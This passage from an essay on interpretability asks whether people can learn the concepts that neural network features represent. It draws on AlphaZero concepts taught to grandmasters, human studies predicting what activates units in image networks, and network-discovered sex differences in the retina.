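Here zₜ⁺ is the network's activations in the preferred continuation, and zₜ⁻ is its activations in a worse one. If the condition holds, moving along v may represent something the plan is meant to increase. For plans meant to prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Other positions that satisfied the same condition served as examples of the concept.

Many directions found in this way would represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They first checked whether examples of a concept could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't already know it, which removed 97.6% of the directions. They then tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and dropped the 27.1% that they could not reconstruct consistently better from AlphaZero's games. About 17 of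 every 1,000 directions passed both steps.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names for the concepts or told them which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

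All four improved after studying the solutions. Three took 12-puzzle tests, and their scores rose from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Altogether, they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5% of the time, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result but can't be ruled out.

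It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying the solutions may just have encouraged the grandmasters to look for more surprising moves, although players at this level already do this routinely. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero gives another reason for caution. Training on examples of one concept improved its play on randomly chosen positions more than training on random positions did, so the examples also taught it something more general. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to separate these effects.

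One of the puzzles illustrates what there was to learn. A grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to g5. Black's best reply was to attack the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreated to e3. This detour, which seems to waste time, leaves Black's king more exposed because the pawn has advanced. A few moves later, White can give up its queen for a bishop and a knight. White is better after this sacrifice only because the pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be lost.

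People already understand each part of this plan. Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against human principles. They describe the concept behind this puzzle as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term goals, but warn that this description may be incomplete and that it isn't immediately clear what the concept's examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two.

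The final test comes fairly close to meeting the re-identification condition, because the grandmasters had to solve new positions without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. But a player could find the right move without recognizing that the position is an example of a particular concept. Researchers could test for this recognition by mixing puzzles from several concepts and asking the players to sort them by concept. The study did not test recombination either, for instance with positions where two of the concepts applied at once.

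The grandmasters gave reasons for their moves. One explained that a queen move was useful because it stopped an enemy knight from reaching a strong square and protected one of White's own. The player justified the move in ordinary chess terms but didn't say what it had in common with the solutions to the other puzzles. By the reason-giving standard, the player had reasons for individual moves but had not shown that they grasped the new concept.

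The filter for novelty also doesn't prove that people lacked these concepts. A pattern might be rare in human games because grandmasters had considered it and thought it unsound. In that case, they would have learned that a familiar idea works better than they had believed.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) present more recent evidence of a gap from another chess program, a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. The result fits that interpretation, but it shows only that the tested concepts were harder to detect. The deeper layers could represent other familiar concepts, or the same ones in a different form.

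### Can people predict what activates a unit?

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers in Tübingen ran a series of experiments testing how well people could tell what activates parts of image-recognition networks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly activated one unit of a network and others that activated it very little. The participants then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated the same unit. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images designed to activate the unit as much as possible, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts on neural networks did no better than other participants.

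These results suggest that people can pick up what a unit responds to within seconds, whether or not they have a word for it. But the examples stayed on the screen while participants chose, so participants could have succeeded by comparing images, like Kelly's subject who can tell two greens apart only when both are in view. To meet the re-identification condition, they would have to succeed after the examples had disappeared.

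People can also match whole images without knowing which part of an image matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a different square in each. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. They were right 66–68% of the time with example images and 60% without any. The examples helped only slightly, even though pointing to the part that matters is about the simplest reason someone could give for their choice.

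In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the original kind of test on 767 units from nine networks. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, and larger or more recent networks were no easier to understand. For two of the networks, the researchers then made the test harder by choosing new photographs with slightly less extreme activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and it was close to chance when the examples were synthetic images. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, so it is unlikely that the less extreme photographs activated them for an entirely different reason.

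We would expect this if people had learned something like "yellow" for the invented colour feature. They could then tell a strong example from an image that was nothing like it, but could not judge where the category ends. Most participants had learned to sort the easy cases, and the experiments did not test whether they could do more.

But participants might have been able to learn more than their low scores on the harder test suggest. They saw each unit only once, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes about it. Much recent work, including the 2026 study by Tigges and colleagues, uses language models instead of people to predict activations. A model's success at this doesn't show that a person could do the same.

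### Sex differences in the retina

Ophthalmologists have learned to see something that a neural network detected first. In 2018, researchers at Google reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists had not known how to do. In 2023, a team at the University of British Columbia studied images showing what influenced such a network's predictions and used them to identify possible differences between male and female retinas. The team then checked these differences on other photographs and confirmed several, including some in the blood vessels. Ophthalmologists who had done no better than chance improved after training on these signs.

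The doctors could apply what they had learned to new photographs, combine it with the rest of their medical knowledge, and explain their answers by pointing to the blood vessels. However, they already had the concepts of blood vessels and sex, and learned only that the two were connected. The network may also use other differences that nobody has identified, so the doctors' success does not show that people can understand everything it detects.

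### What would a failure to learn show?

People who fail to learn a concept for a feature might have needed better examples, more time or more background knowledge. Most people would probably fail to learn AlphaZero's concepts from a few puzzles because they don't know enough chess. Schut and colleagues chose world champions for this reason. They suggest that even the champions might have benefited from more time and the chance to try moves against AlphaZero.

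People might also fail to learn a concept because they cannot perceive the differences it depends on. For example, some birds see contrasts in dark feathers that people cannot, but a camera could translate these into visible colours. Someone who then learned to sort the feathers would have overcome a limit of their eyesight, and might never have had difficulty with the concept. Researchers should therefore check that learners can perceive the differences before concluding that they cannot understand the concept.

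People might also fail to learn a concept because of the feature itself. If the feature mixes several unrelated things or is an artefact of a sparse autoencoder, there may be no single concept to learn. A person might still memorize a list of cases, but would do badly on kinds of examples that weren't on it.

If people failed to learn a concept from examples, the failure would be more informative if another network could learn it from the same examples, because this would show the examples contained enough information. It would be more informative still if many experts failed despite plenty of practice, feedback and examples just outside the category as well as inside it. This would be good evidence that people cannot learn the concept by these methods, though they might still be able to learn it another way, such as through the slow research that gave physicists the concept of spin.

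Even if people never learned the concept that matches the feature, that would not show that the feature has no content. On Millikan's or Shea's theory, the feature's content does not depend on whether people can learn the concept. It would depend on that only under a theory that ties content to what human interpreters can understand.
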